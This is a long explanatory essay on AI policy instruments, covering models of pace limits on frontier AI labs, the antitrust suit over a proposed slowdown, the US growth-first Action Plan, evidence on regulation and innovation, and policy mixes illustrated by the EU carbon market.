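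A shared speed limit reduces the risk to about 6%, but it almost halts capability research and stretches an 18-month timeline to nearly six years. If the limit may delay AI by a year at most, the risk is 47%, only about 7 percentage points lower than with the safety requirement. Using both, with 7.7% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, lowers the risk to about 16% in the model. The model therefore supports adding a speed limit to a safety requirement much more clearly than it supports choosing one over the other.

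Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race because it doesn't change any lab's hurdle. Its audits could still reduce risk by making labs take more care or by making their safety research more productive, but the labs would speed up in response, which would offset part of the benefit. His model doesn't cover the quality of the audits. An auditor could slow a lab by persuading its board to hold back a dangerous model, but the auditor's advice isn't binding.

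Voluntary restraint by one company, such as Anthropic's delay, helps only a little. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57%. This has about a quarter of the effect of applying the same limit to all three labs. A joint pledge wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

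Publishing all capability research immediately would also end the race in this model, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its own work added. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals would read whatever the labs published.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The figures of 18 months, three labs and 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan didn't measure how strongly labs fear losing the prize. He assumed that competing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the value of κ that would lead them to do so. The 8.3% hurdle is therefore the one that would explain racing at that speed, and the model is no evidence that labs race that hard.

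Different inputs give quite different sizes, though mostly in the same direction:

- If the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, labs spend only 8% on research and the risk falls to 49% without any rule.
- If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a lab's hurdle falls to 1.7%, about seven times the industry's. A common rule without a deadline then cuts the risk from 25% to about 4%.
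- If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ leads labs to spend exactly half their compute on research. The same happens if the period is shorter than about 13 months.
- If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, slowing down would only increase the danger, because people would live longer with each dangerous model.

Supporters and opponents of pace limits disagree most about this last point. Amodei argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, which would make the extra months productive. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the probability of a catastrophe.

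### Fixing the danger or fixing the date

A regulator that limits the pace of AI development without knowing how productive safety research is has to choose which outcome to fix. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the general problem in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). For example, a regulator may want a factory to cut its pollution without knowing exactly what that costs. It can tax each tonne, which sets a price, or order a cut of a certain size, which sets a quantity.

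Suppose a factory's first tonne of pollution costs about $1 to cut, the second $2 and so on, but the regulator's estimates may all be $2 too high or too low. A tax of $8 a tonne leads the factory to cut 6 tonnes if costs are higher than expected and 10 if they are lower. An order to cut 8 tonnes always gets 8, but the last tonne costs $10 in the first case and $6 in the second. The regulator is therefore uncertain about the amount of pollution under the tax and about the cost of cutting it under the order.

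Weitzman showed that the choice between taxing a factory's pollution and ordering it to cut a set amount depends on whether the cost to the factory or the benefit to everyone else changes faster with each extra tonne cut. If every tonne does about the same damage, the tax is better, because the factory cuts more when cutting is cheap. The order is better if damage rises sharply beyond some point, as when the fish in a lake start to die.

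*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the contrast to pace limits, although neither of its alternatives is really a price. A risk ceiling fixes the danger and lets the delay vary. In the paper's scenario, a ceiling requires 12 months of delay if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Compute floors, pauses and lags fix the delay, so the danger varies. If safety research achieves nothing, floors that cause a year's delay raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows progress most near the end, when models are most dangerous.

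Weitzman's test doesn't settle the choice for AI, because people see a sudden jump in damage on both sides, from a catastrophe on one and from losing the lead to a rival country on the other. Many American officials think losing the lead would be just as bad. So a government will want to promise limits on both the danger and the length of the delay, and Gan calculates when it can promise both.

In Gan's scenario, the three labs together may create a danger of at most about 4.9% a month, or 1.6% per lab. No step in capability may arrive more than a year late, which is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Without any safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a lab spends all its compute on safety research, each halving takes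 about 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. No policy can meet both limits unless safety research is at least 57% (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as Gan assumes.

That is a minimum, since the lab also has to develop the model. Gan describes a policy that would work at 69% of the assumed productivity. The lab uses all its compute for safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest goes to safety. The probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work at between 57% and 69% of the assumed productivity.

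The five-year figure doesn't show how the loss is spread over time. Customers would get no services for the first 30 months, and the lab would have no sales to pay for more chips.

The cost falls quickly if the regulator can be more confident about how productive safety research is. If it can rule out productivity below the assumed level, the cheapest policy of this kind needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start, costs customers 4.1% over five years, and leaves a risk of about 8%. A government could therefore make a pace limit cheaper by first paying for better evidence on how much safety research reduces danger.

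### A speed limit that changes

A government can set some limits later, as it learns more about the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator that does this when one firm controls a technology that may turn out to be good or bad for society. People learn which it is by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up is risky because the firm can't undo it, while waiting delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it wants to scale up faster because it cares more about the gains, or less about the harm, than society does.

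An *adaptive speed limit* caps how far the firm can scale up in each period, and the regulator changes the cap as it learns. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only what it knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including a tax, gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however much it favours speed.

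With a cap on the pace of development, the regulator doesn't have to find out what the firm knows. The cap stops the firm if it wants to go faster. If the firm goes slower than the cap, it must have a reason to wait, such as private evidence that the technology is dangerous. Society, which is more cautious than the firm, would then want to wait too.

Among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. That matters for AI because firms that expect a government to relax its rules will plan for it. Lifland and colleagues' advice to adjust compute floors as evaluators measure new capabilities is close to an adaptive speed limit, whereas Amodei's 60 to 90 days is fixed.

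The result covers a single firm without rivals, and a policy that is best in the worst case may do worse than others on average. The regulator also has to know the technology's level at all times and how much good or harm it would do at each level, both of which are hard to know for AI.

### The cost of delay

The most serious objection to pace limits is that they would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of a one-year delay. Gan's racing model leaves out this harm almost completely because it includes only the labs' own gains and losses, so it understates the harm of the rule that takes 69 months.

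Supporters reply that a limit on capability research leaves existing models in use. Under the AI Futures Project's floors, customers would get at least 70% of all compute, compared with 45% in Gan's full-speed scenario, so they could use current models more while they waited for newer ones.

Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25% a month, so a year's delay loses about 3% of the value at stake. If the rate were 2.75% a month, a year's delay would lose more than a quarter of the value. Under his equations, a common rule would then put 3.1% of compute into capability research, the dangerous period would last about three years, and the probability of catastrophe would be 33%. Even someone who discounts the future that heavily should want a long delay if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%.

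The conclusion is much more sensitive to the probability of such a catastrophe. In surveys, the median AI researcher puts it at 5 to 10%. With Gan's numbers, a 10% probability at full speed would justify a delay of about 16 months, and a 5% probability only about four months. Gan thinks the figure used in his model should be higher than most published estimates, because the model assumes that development runs at full speed, which other forecasters don't assume. Still, someone who accepts the survey figures has reason to support Amodei's modest proposals and little reason to support a long halt.

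### Measuring danger and speed

A risk ceiling also requires someone to measure the risk. Assessors would have to distinguish a company whose monthly probability of catastrophe is 1% from one whose probability is 3%, with no past catastrophes to check their estimates against. Even with full compliance, Gan's ceiling of 4.9% a month would allow a 77% probability of catastrophe over 30 months if the risk stayed at the limit throughout. In his simulations, the total is 8% because the risk stays far below the limit for most of the period.

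The other rules regulate things that are easier to observe than danger. Inspectors can find large data centres and can usually tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and publishing the results only partly helps, since work as poor as GPT-6 Astra's would still count towards the floor. A company that may use only a certain share of its compute for research can also buy more compute. In Gan's model, a lab that has to halve its research share regains its old research speed by doubling its chips.

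Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities directly and tighten the floors if models improved too fast. They suggest a combined index of many tests, some of them secret so that companies can't train for them. The index would measure what a pace limit is supposed to control, but it wouldn't show how dangerous each new capability is, so the government would still have to decide how fast is too fast.

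Some critics think the biggest problem is who sets the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of its main competitors, both responded favourably to the proposal. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers Karpf's objection by calling for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stronger laws and companies to remain liable for harm. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees with both points but considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

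### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's first essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers argue that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

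The economics behind the complaint is sound. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly save money and no longer have to fear each other, while customers get worse products. In Gan's racing model, the common rule sets the speed that maximises the labs' combined profits, which is also the speed a cartel would choose. The case for allowing such an agreement is that a slowdown, unlike an agreement to raise prices, also protects people outside the industry.

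In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five, so measures that keep more companies in the race, which antitrust officials normally want, would increase the risk. Gan suggests that the law should distinguish agreements on safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output. He doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless, but notes that the Justice Department already judges some joint research and standard-setting case by case, weighing benefits against harm to competition. Even the accord's regular meetings, which cover only safety controls, may raise antitrust concerns.

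A law limiting the pace of AI development would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. It would also work better than a voluntary pledge, which exposes companies to lawsuits and, in Gan's model, falls apart because each lab gains by breaking it. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reduce the legal risk of sharing safety methods, but a limit that binds every lab would still need a government order.

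## Putting growth and competitiveness first

The Trump administration would have to give that order, and it has mostly treated speed as the way to reach every other goal. In the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three of the president's advisers wrote that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and enjoy the economic and military benefits. People who hold this view regard speed, competitiveness and safety as the same goal. If they are right, a government can concentrate on growth and doesn't need a separate instrument for safety.

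### The case that the goals are one

Speed leads to competitiveness because a company with the best model attracts customers, spends the revenue on chips and builds the next model sooner. Customers also write software around the model and train their staff to use it, so they are slow to switch. Michael Kratsios runs the White House science office, which coordinates the plan. In his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (2025), he told senators that foreign adoption of American AI mattered as much as having the best models.

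Competitiveness promotes safety because the leading country sets the standards. If hospitals in Brazil use American models, American tests and safeguards help protect their patients. If they use Chinese models, officials in Washington have no say in how safe those models are. A country that slows its AI development for the sake of safety could therefore leave the world using less safe AI.

Speed also leads to safety directly, through customers. A bank won't let an AI agent move money if the agent might send it to the wrong account, so a developer that wants banks' business has to make its agents reliable. The White House lists distrust among the reasons health care and other industries have been slow to adopt AI. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, an undated paper about the policy debates of 2023, the economist James Broughel calls this pressure "regulation by markets".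 He argues that companies have strong reasons to fix problems that threaten their money or reputation, and do so faster and more precisely than governments.

Restrictions also do harm that is easy to overlook. In a 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, Joshua Levine points out that the long-run harm of a rule is the products that nobody builds. Patients, for example, don't protest about the lack of a medicine that never existed. An essay in Lawfare adds that early rules favour the established companies that can best comply with them, and may irreversibly change the direction of the technology.

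Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner formalized the growth-first idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technology in which each month brings a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6% if the stage lasts ten months and 4.9% if it lasts five. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people are more willing to give up consumption for safety. Faster progress could therefore reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the danger at first.

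### When one instrument is enough

Suppose each unit of a growth policy, such as faster permits, adds 2 points of speed, 1 point of lead over rivals and half a point of safety. The government wants at least 4 points of speed, 2 of lead and 2 of safety. Four units are enough, because they add 8, 4 and 2. The extra speed and lead are acceptable because the targets are minimums.

The same policy would fail with exact targets, as in Tinbergen's original version, because one instrument can move the goals only in fixed proportions. A growth-first policy therefore works only if the goals are minimums, which is how most politicians think about growth. All three effects must also be positive. If each unit of the policy lowered safety by half a point, four units would lower it by 2 points, and no amount would reach the safety target.

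The effect on the lead depends on how quickly rivals catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a polemical law article, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Research and Technology*, Kratsios (2026) likewise said that America's comfortable lead of 2020 had narrowed significantly by 2024, and gave this as a reason for the plan, which starts with deregulation. But until late 2023 the United States had hardly any federal rules on frontier AI that could have slowed its companies down.

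The more important doubt is about safety. Customers pay for protection from harms they would suffer themselves, but they have much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a thief rob somebody else's bank. Some would rather have fewer safeguards, since filters also block harmless requests. Companies' promises are a weak substitute. Broughel commended OpenAI's pledge of compute for safety research, but OpenAI disbanded the team in charge within a year.

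In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model of a race for compute, cheaper compute helps safety only if safety work keeps up with performance. Because Gan's model includes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's effect, slowing down backfires in it if safety researchers learn nothing in the extra time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point about wealth also depends on somebody spending the money on safety. If companies won't do so on their own, the government needs a second instrument.

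Broughel wants regulators to prove that a problem exists and then compare several remedies before they act. This is sensible for frequent harms, such as biased facial recognition, because officials can count the errors. For a disaster that would happen only once, the proof would come too late. He accepts that existential risks deserve priority if someone shows that they are large enough, but he warns against "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss dictates what people do. In surveys, however, the median AI researcher puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 5 to 10%, which is not tiny.

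### The Action Plan after a year

The White House used more than one instrument. The 103 recommendations in its plan include several safety instruments, such as stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and a research programme on how AI systems work internally and how to control them. The White House justifies that research partly on growth-first grounds, arguing that the armed forces can't make full use of systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

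The plan also makes support conditional on states' AI rules. Agencies are to give a state less AI funding if its rules might make the funding less effective. In December 2025 the president ordered officials to identify state AI laws to challenge, and a month later the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court. Free-market groups want Congress to go further and override some state AI laws for a limited time. They argue in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* that this would help startups compete and attract investment while existing laws still applied.

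The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the public evidence up to 27 August 2026 on every recommendation in the plan. The administration had completed 7, partly carried out 54 and started work on 9. The researchers could not verify the other 33, some of which may involve secret work. They found mostly guidance, calls for applications and new programmes, and far fewer finished projects.

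| Area | What the government has done | What the audit did not find |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Chosen four sites for data centres; picked a company to negotiate a lease at one of them | A completed data centre |
| Permits | Put the first data-centre projects on a fast track | Evidence of shorter waits |
| Electricity grid | Offered about $1.9 billion for better power lines | New transmission capacity |
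| Exports | Received 78 applications to sell packages of American AI | A named package or a financing deal |
| Compute for researchers | Supported more than 600 research teams | The market for trading compute that the plan proposed |

The audit can't show whether putting growth first works, because little of the growth policy has been implemented yet. The Wilson Center attributes the slow construction to how hard it has become to build anything in America, not to the administration. On safety, government testers have published evaluations of several Chinese models, but the researchers found no new enforcement of DNA screening. The administration also abandoned its own approach for two and a half weeks in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

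### Does regulation slow innovation?

The growth-first case assumes that rules greatly reduce innovation. One of the most careful estimates comes from France, where companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, compares the patents filed by French companies of different sizes.

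Bigger companies are generally more likely to patent, but the share that does so drops sharply just below 50 employees. When demand in their export markets rose for reasons outside their control, most companies invented more. Those just below the threshold responded much less, because growing would have brought extra duties. In a model of the whole economy that Aghion and colleagues fitted to these results, the rules act like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.4%.

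The loss was mainly in small improvements, and major inventions were hardly affected. This makes sense, because a company with 48 employees that expects to double in size will cross the threshold anyway, while one that expects to hire three people can easily decide not to. The estimate includes the losses from the rules but not the benefits to employees.

The French rules were labour rules, and their effect came from a threshold. American proposals such as the FRONTIER Act also put heavier duties on larger developers, so a startup just below the threshold might limit its growth. But the leading labs are far above it, so the French results are weak evidence of how much a safety rule for all of those labs would slow their research.

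Privacy law is a closer comparison. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and cut launches of new apps by half. They put the long-run loss at about a third of the value users got from apps, without counting the value of better privacy. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, cite another study which found that the GDPR moved companies from radical inventions towards small improvements. That is the opposite of the French pattern, so the kind of innovation that suffers also depends on the rule.

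Meyers and de Streel argue that regulation is neither good nor bad for innovation in itself. They start from the economist Michael Porter's 1991 claim that strict environmental rules can help companies, which later researchers split into three versions. The narrow version is that rules change the direction of innovation, and the weak version is that they cause some innovation that would not otherwise happen. Both have reasonable support. The strong version, that rules make companies more productive overall, is more controversial. Abiri seems to rely on it when he writes that environmental standards created the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, but Tesla also had its government loan.

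The same paper gives examples in both directions. When the EU made GSM its compulsory standard for mobile phones, Nokia and Ericsson, which had helped to develop it, became world leaders in network equipment. The standard came before the market leadership, the reverse of the White House's order of events. But the GDPR did not create the thriving privacy-technology industry that European lawmakers had hoped for.

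According to Meyers and de Streel, rules help innovation most when they correct a real market failure, set an ambitious goal and let companies choose how to meet it. Companies also need a realistic alternative to what they do now. Applied to AI, this favours a rule that a model must withstand a month of attacks by paid hackers over one that prescribes a particular filter. Much of the evidence comes from environmental policy, though, where a cleaner technology often existed already. Nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI reliably controllable, so a strict rule on control might simply stop development. Some people would welcome that, but it wouldn't be innovation-friendly. (Amazon, Microsoft and several regulators supported the project, so its sponsors do not all want the same answer.)

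The best-known figures on the EU's AI Act come from a 2021 forecast by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of much technology regulation, which predicted that the act would cost €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose cost figures the forecast used, objected that those costs applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that were not already taking the required precautions. The act's effects are hard to evaluate so far because most of the "high-risk" rules are still to come and investors have mostly been reacting to what they expect.

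Comparing investment in Europe and America doesn't settle the question either. Furman writes in *Regulating AI* that the United States is ahead of Europe in AI "for many reasons", and flexible rules are at most one of them. The evidence Levine cites on American state laws is also mostly about expectations. Colorado's governor worried that his state's AI law would deter companies, and dozens of local businesses agreed. Levine also notes that state legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024 but passed fewer than 100. Counts of proposed laws, which opponents of state regulation often quote, therefore exaggerate the burden.

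### Does public support speed up innovation?

Scepticism about government can also apply to subsidies. *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, examines what happened to AI inventors after their country adopted its first national AI policy. The paper is undated but mentions Meta's pay offers to researchers in mid-2025, so it was finished after that.

The study covers 188 policies from 42 countries and about 1.6 million AI patent applications filed from 2006 to 2019. It uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes in two groups over the same period, here inventors in countries that had adopted a policy and inventors in countries that had not yet done so or never did. After adoption, inventors filed 9.1% fewer AI patents a year than expected from the comparison. At the sample's average of 1.47 patents a year, that is about one fewer patent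 per inventor every seven or eight years. Inventors in adopting countries still filed more patents than before, but their output grew more slowly than elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the slowdown. One is that public support leads scientists to try riskier ideas, which often fail. After a policy, inventors' patents had fewer close predecessors, and unusual patents were more likely both to receive no citations and to become highly cited. If so, the riskier work slows progress at first but leads to breakthroughs later. The other is that officials choose badly. American government-funded AI patents were less often among the most cited after 2011 than before.

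The study has several weaknesses:

- The data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and patents are a poor measure of frontier AI, because labs keep many of their best methods secret.
- "Policy" covers everything from research grants to ethical guidelines and regulation, so the 9.1% is not an estimate of the effect of funding. The estimated effects of grants and of regulation were both negative.
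- The American policy that counts as the first is a robotics programme from 2011. Around that time the share of National Science Foundation awards going to AI rose from about 7% to 10%, which is a small change to credit or blame for what American inventors did in the following decade.
- Countries where the number of AI inventors was already falling behind were more likely to adopt a policy. Patent counts showed no clear decline beforehand, but governments may still have acted because they expected one.
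- The fall in citations, a rough measure of quality, is only weakly significant in the main test.

China may also distort the comparison. It published its national AI plan in 2017, so it probably served as a comparison country for earlier adopters such as the United States while its own patent filings were rising rapidly. VoxChina's *AI Patents in the United States and China* describes a long-standing concern that government policy rather than better technology produced part of that boom. If so, inventors elsewhere would look less productive than they were.

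Other evidence on public money is more favourable. In a study of defence research in rich countries, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that when governments paid for 10% more research, companies spent about 5% more of their own money on it. The results for industrial policy in general are mixed. In *Shaping Innovation*, Baquié, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied such policies around the world. To separate cause from effect, they used cases in which governments were retaliating against other countries' policies rather than responding to how their own industries were doing. On average, the policies did not raise domestic patent applications over four years, but they did when governments aimed them at markets that work badly, such as young industries or low-carbon technology.

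Economists would expect that result, given the principle of targeting. By the same reasoning, public money probably adds more when spent on safety research, which resembles low-carbon technology, than on building frontier models.

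## What happens when instruments are combined

Economists usually estimate the effect of one policy at a time, as Aghion and colleagues did for French labour rules, but governments apply many at once. Tinbergen's table B works only if the effects of those policies add up, and people disagree about AI policy partly because they make different guesses about whether they do. Supporters of separate instruments expect the effects of a research subsidy and a safety standard to add up. Mission directors hope that grants and purchase contracts will reinforce each other, while many who put growth first expect safety rules to cancel what subsidies achieve.

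### From conflict to synergy

Del Rio and Howlett sort combinations of instruments into four kinds. Suppose a government has two instruments, each of which would prevent 10 accidents a year on its own.

- In a *strong conflict*, the two together prevent fewer than 10, so adding the second makes things worse.
- In a *weak conflict*, they prevent more than 10 but fewer than 20.
- With *full complementarity*, they prevent exactly 20.
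- With *synergy*, they prevent more than 20.

Only full complementarity fits Tinbergen's table exactly. A weak conflict between instruments isn't necessarily a reason to drop one, since preventing 15 accidents may still be worth the cost of both.

How hard a conflict is to resolve also depends on where it arises. In a *horizontal* conflict, the instruments operate at the same level of government, as when one government subsidises data centres and also makes them wait years for permits. Officials can often fix this by adjusting one of the two. A *vertical* conflict runs between levels, for instance between a national government and its states. Del Rio and Howlett think vertical conflicts are harder to resolve because each level has its own goals, and they expect bargaining to matter more than technical analysis. The Trump administration's plan to give less AI funding to states with strict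 AI rules is a vertical conflict, which recalculating the subsidy would not settle.

They also point out that few governments design their mixes. Most add new tools on top of old ones, which was roughly the complaint about the conditions in the CHIPS Act. In a 2016 article on policy mixes, Karoline Rogge and Kristin Reichardt offered two tests for the result. *Consistency* means that the instruments and goals at least don't contradict each other. *Coherence* means that the people who make and carry out the policies work together. The American measures of June 2026 did poorly on both, because the Commerce Department's directive clashed with a voluntary testing order issued only ten days earlier, and other agencies had not reviewed the directive.

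### When one goal needs several tools

*Using a Policy Mix for Pollution Control* (Lehmann, 2008) finds two general reasons to combine policies in its review of studies that disagree with the older economic view. Economists used to argue that a government should use a single tax or permit system and abolish overlapping policies, because either one corrects the harm from pollution efficiently on its own.

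Combining instruments can make sense for two reasons. Several failures may make each other worse, as pollution and research spillovers do in the climate models, or the ideal single policy may cost too much to run. A tax on each dumped bottle would be the simplest way to stop litter, but nobody can catch every litterer. A deposit on each bottle and a refund for returning it have much the same effect, and both are easy to enforce. Similarly, nobody can measure the danger from an AI model well enough to set the ideal fine, so a combination of incident reports, audits and liability may come closer to the ideal than any one of them alone.

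Bennear and Stavins (2007), in *Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments*, consider constraints the policy-maker can't remove, often political ones. If Congress will never tax compute, a standard plus a subsidy may be the best policy left. But Bennear and Stavins warn that such arguments don't justify every mix governments use.

One rule for combining policy instruments is to use one per target, plus one for each further market failure. When Braathen (2007) tried to apply this rule to real cases in *Instrument Mixes for Environmental Policy*, he found it hard to count either the targets or the instruments. AI policy has the same problem, since the White House Accord could count as one instrument or as four layers of safeguards. Braathen concluded that there are good reasons to combine instruments, but that they seldom explain the combinations in use.

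### A subsidy under a fixed cap

The European Union's carbon market is the clearest case of one instrument cancelling another. The EU issues a limited number of tradable allowances, and power stations and factories need one for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Several member states also subsidise renewable electricity.

A simple example is an emissions trading system with 100 allowances, each covering one tonne. Without any policy, power stations would emit 80 tonnes and factories 60. Each euro on the allowance price makes each group cut one more tonne, so the price settles at €20, with power stations emitting 60 tonnes and factories 40. One country then pays for wind farms that replace 10 tonnes of power-station emissions, at €50 a tonne.

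| | Cap alone | Cap and subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance price | €20 | €15 |
| Power stations | 60 tonnes | 55 tonnes |
| Factories | 40 tonnes | 45 tonnes |
| Total emissions | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Cost of all the cuts | €400 | €725 |

The wind farms leave 10 allowances unsold, so the price falls until other emitters buy them. Power stations buy half of them and cut their emissions less, and factories, perhaps in another country, buy the rest. Total emissions don't change, whereas without the cap the subsidy would have cut them by 10 tonnes. The cuts also cost €325 more, because expensive wind power has replaced cheaper savings elsewhere.

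Economists call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing down in one place makes another rise. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (Ritz, 2021) puts the effect at 100% under a fixed cap, meaning that emissions cuts in one place are fully offset elsewhere. The subsidy may still be worth paying for other reasons, such as making wind power cheaper later or persuading politicians to accept a lower cap.

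A reform agreed in 2018 weakened the effect. When companies hold a large surplus of unused allowances, the EU now auctions fewer new ones and puts the difference, 24% of the surplus each year, into a reserve. Since 2023 it has cancelled whatever the reserve holds above a limit. The cap therefore depends on what happens in the market, as Perino, Ritz and van Benthem explain in *Understanding overlapping policies* (2019). If a wind farm frees one allowance and the surplus stays large for five years, about three quarters of that allowance will go into the reserve and be cancelled, leaving a quarter for somebody else to use. According to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026), the EU has removed over 3 billion allowances this way since 2023. That is about three years' emissions from the companies in the scheme.

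The main caveat is that the reserve weakens the waterbed effect only temporarily (Perino 2018, *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*). Once the surplus shrinks, the reserve stops absorbing allowances and the effect returns. Timing can even reverse the result. If a country announces today that it will close its coal plants in 2035, companies expect allowances to be cheap then and save fewer of them now. The surplus is then smaller, so the EU cancels fewer allowances and total emissions can rise.

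*Overlapping Climate Policies* (Perino, Ritz and van Benthem, 2025) finds that some national policies complement the carbon market while others backfire in this way. The effect also depends on where emissions change. Suppose a coal closure saves 10 tonnes at home but the country imports electricity that causes 4 tonnes elsewhere in the EU. Only 6 allowances are freed, and if others use a quarter of those, the real saving is 4.5 tonnes. Ritz notes that hardly anyone studied the imports before 2018, because the net saving was zero with or without them.

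The EU is now partly undoing the reform. In 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances, so that the reserve could release more of them in the next decade (European Parliament, *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*). On 24 November the Parliament voted by 403 to 78, with 146 abstentions, for a compromise with the member states that raises the threshold for cancelling allowances from 400 to 700 million (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*). According to the carbon-market network ICAP, the Commission has also proposed a slower decline in the cap after 2030, so that companies would still receive new allowances in the 2040s instead of the supply ending around 2039. A member state that subsidises wind power can't know how much its money will achieve, because that depends on rules that others keep changing.

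### Sixty-nine breaks in emissions

The carbon market shows that one instrument can cancel another's effect, but not how often this happens. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence on this among about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022.

Stechemesser and colleagues started with drops in emissions and looked for policies that could explain them, whereas most evaluations start with a policy and look for its effect. They modelled emissions in each country's buildings, electricity, industry and transport, using income, population, weather and the country's own trend. An algorithm then searched for sudden, lasting drops compared with similar countries, without using any information about when governments had acted. Finally, the researchers checked which policies governments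 had adopted or tightened within two years of each drop.

The study found 69 breaks, in which emissions fell by an average of 19.4%. In 63 of them, a government had changed at least one policy around the time of the break, and in 70% of those cases it had changed two or more. Together, the breaks saved between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of emissions.

Most instruments worked better in combination. Buildings' emissions, for example, fell by about 32% when bans on fossil-fuel heating were part of a mix and by about 13% when the bans were used alone. Labels on appliances and cars appeared only in mixes. Taxation, which in this study includes carbon prices and fuel taxes, was the only instrument that did about as well or better alone in every sector. Combining it with other instruments also often made them work. In rich countries' electricity sectors, no subsidy produced a large break in emissions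 by itself. In developing countries' electricity sectors, subsidies alone accounted for two thirds of the successes, but there were few successes.

When a government uses several policies at once, the best-known one can draw attention away from the others. Earlier research credited the fall in emissions from British power stations around 2015 mainly to a minimum carbon price that began in 2013, but during those years the government also held auctions for renewable power, tightened air-pollution standards and announced a phase-out of coal power.

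A larger fall in emissions under a policy mix doesn't prove synergy, however. If bans alone cut emissions by 13%, the other policies in the mix would have to cut the remaining emissions by about 22% to reach 32% in total. That is close to the average break for buildings, so the effects could simply be adding up. Stechemesser and colleagues acknowledge that one policy may dominate a mix, or that another may weaken it. INET Oxford, the institute of their Oxford co-authors, says in its summary, *Our climate policy explorer shows which climate policies have succeeded*, that more policies don't necessarily bring better outcomes.

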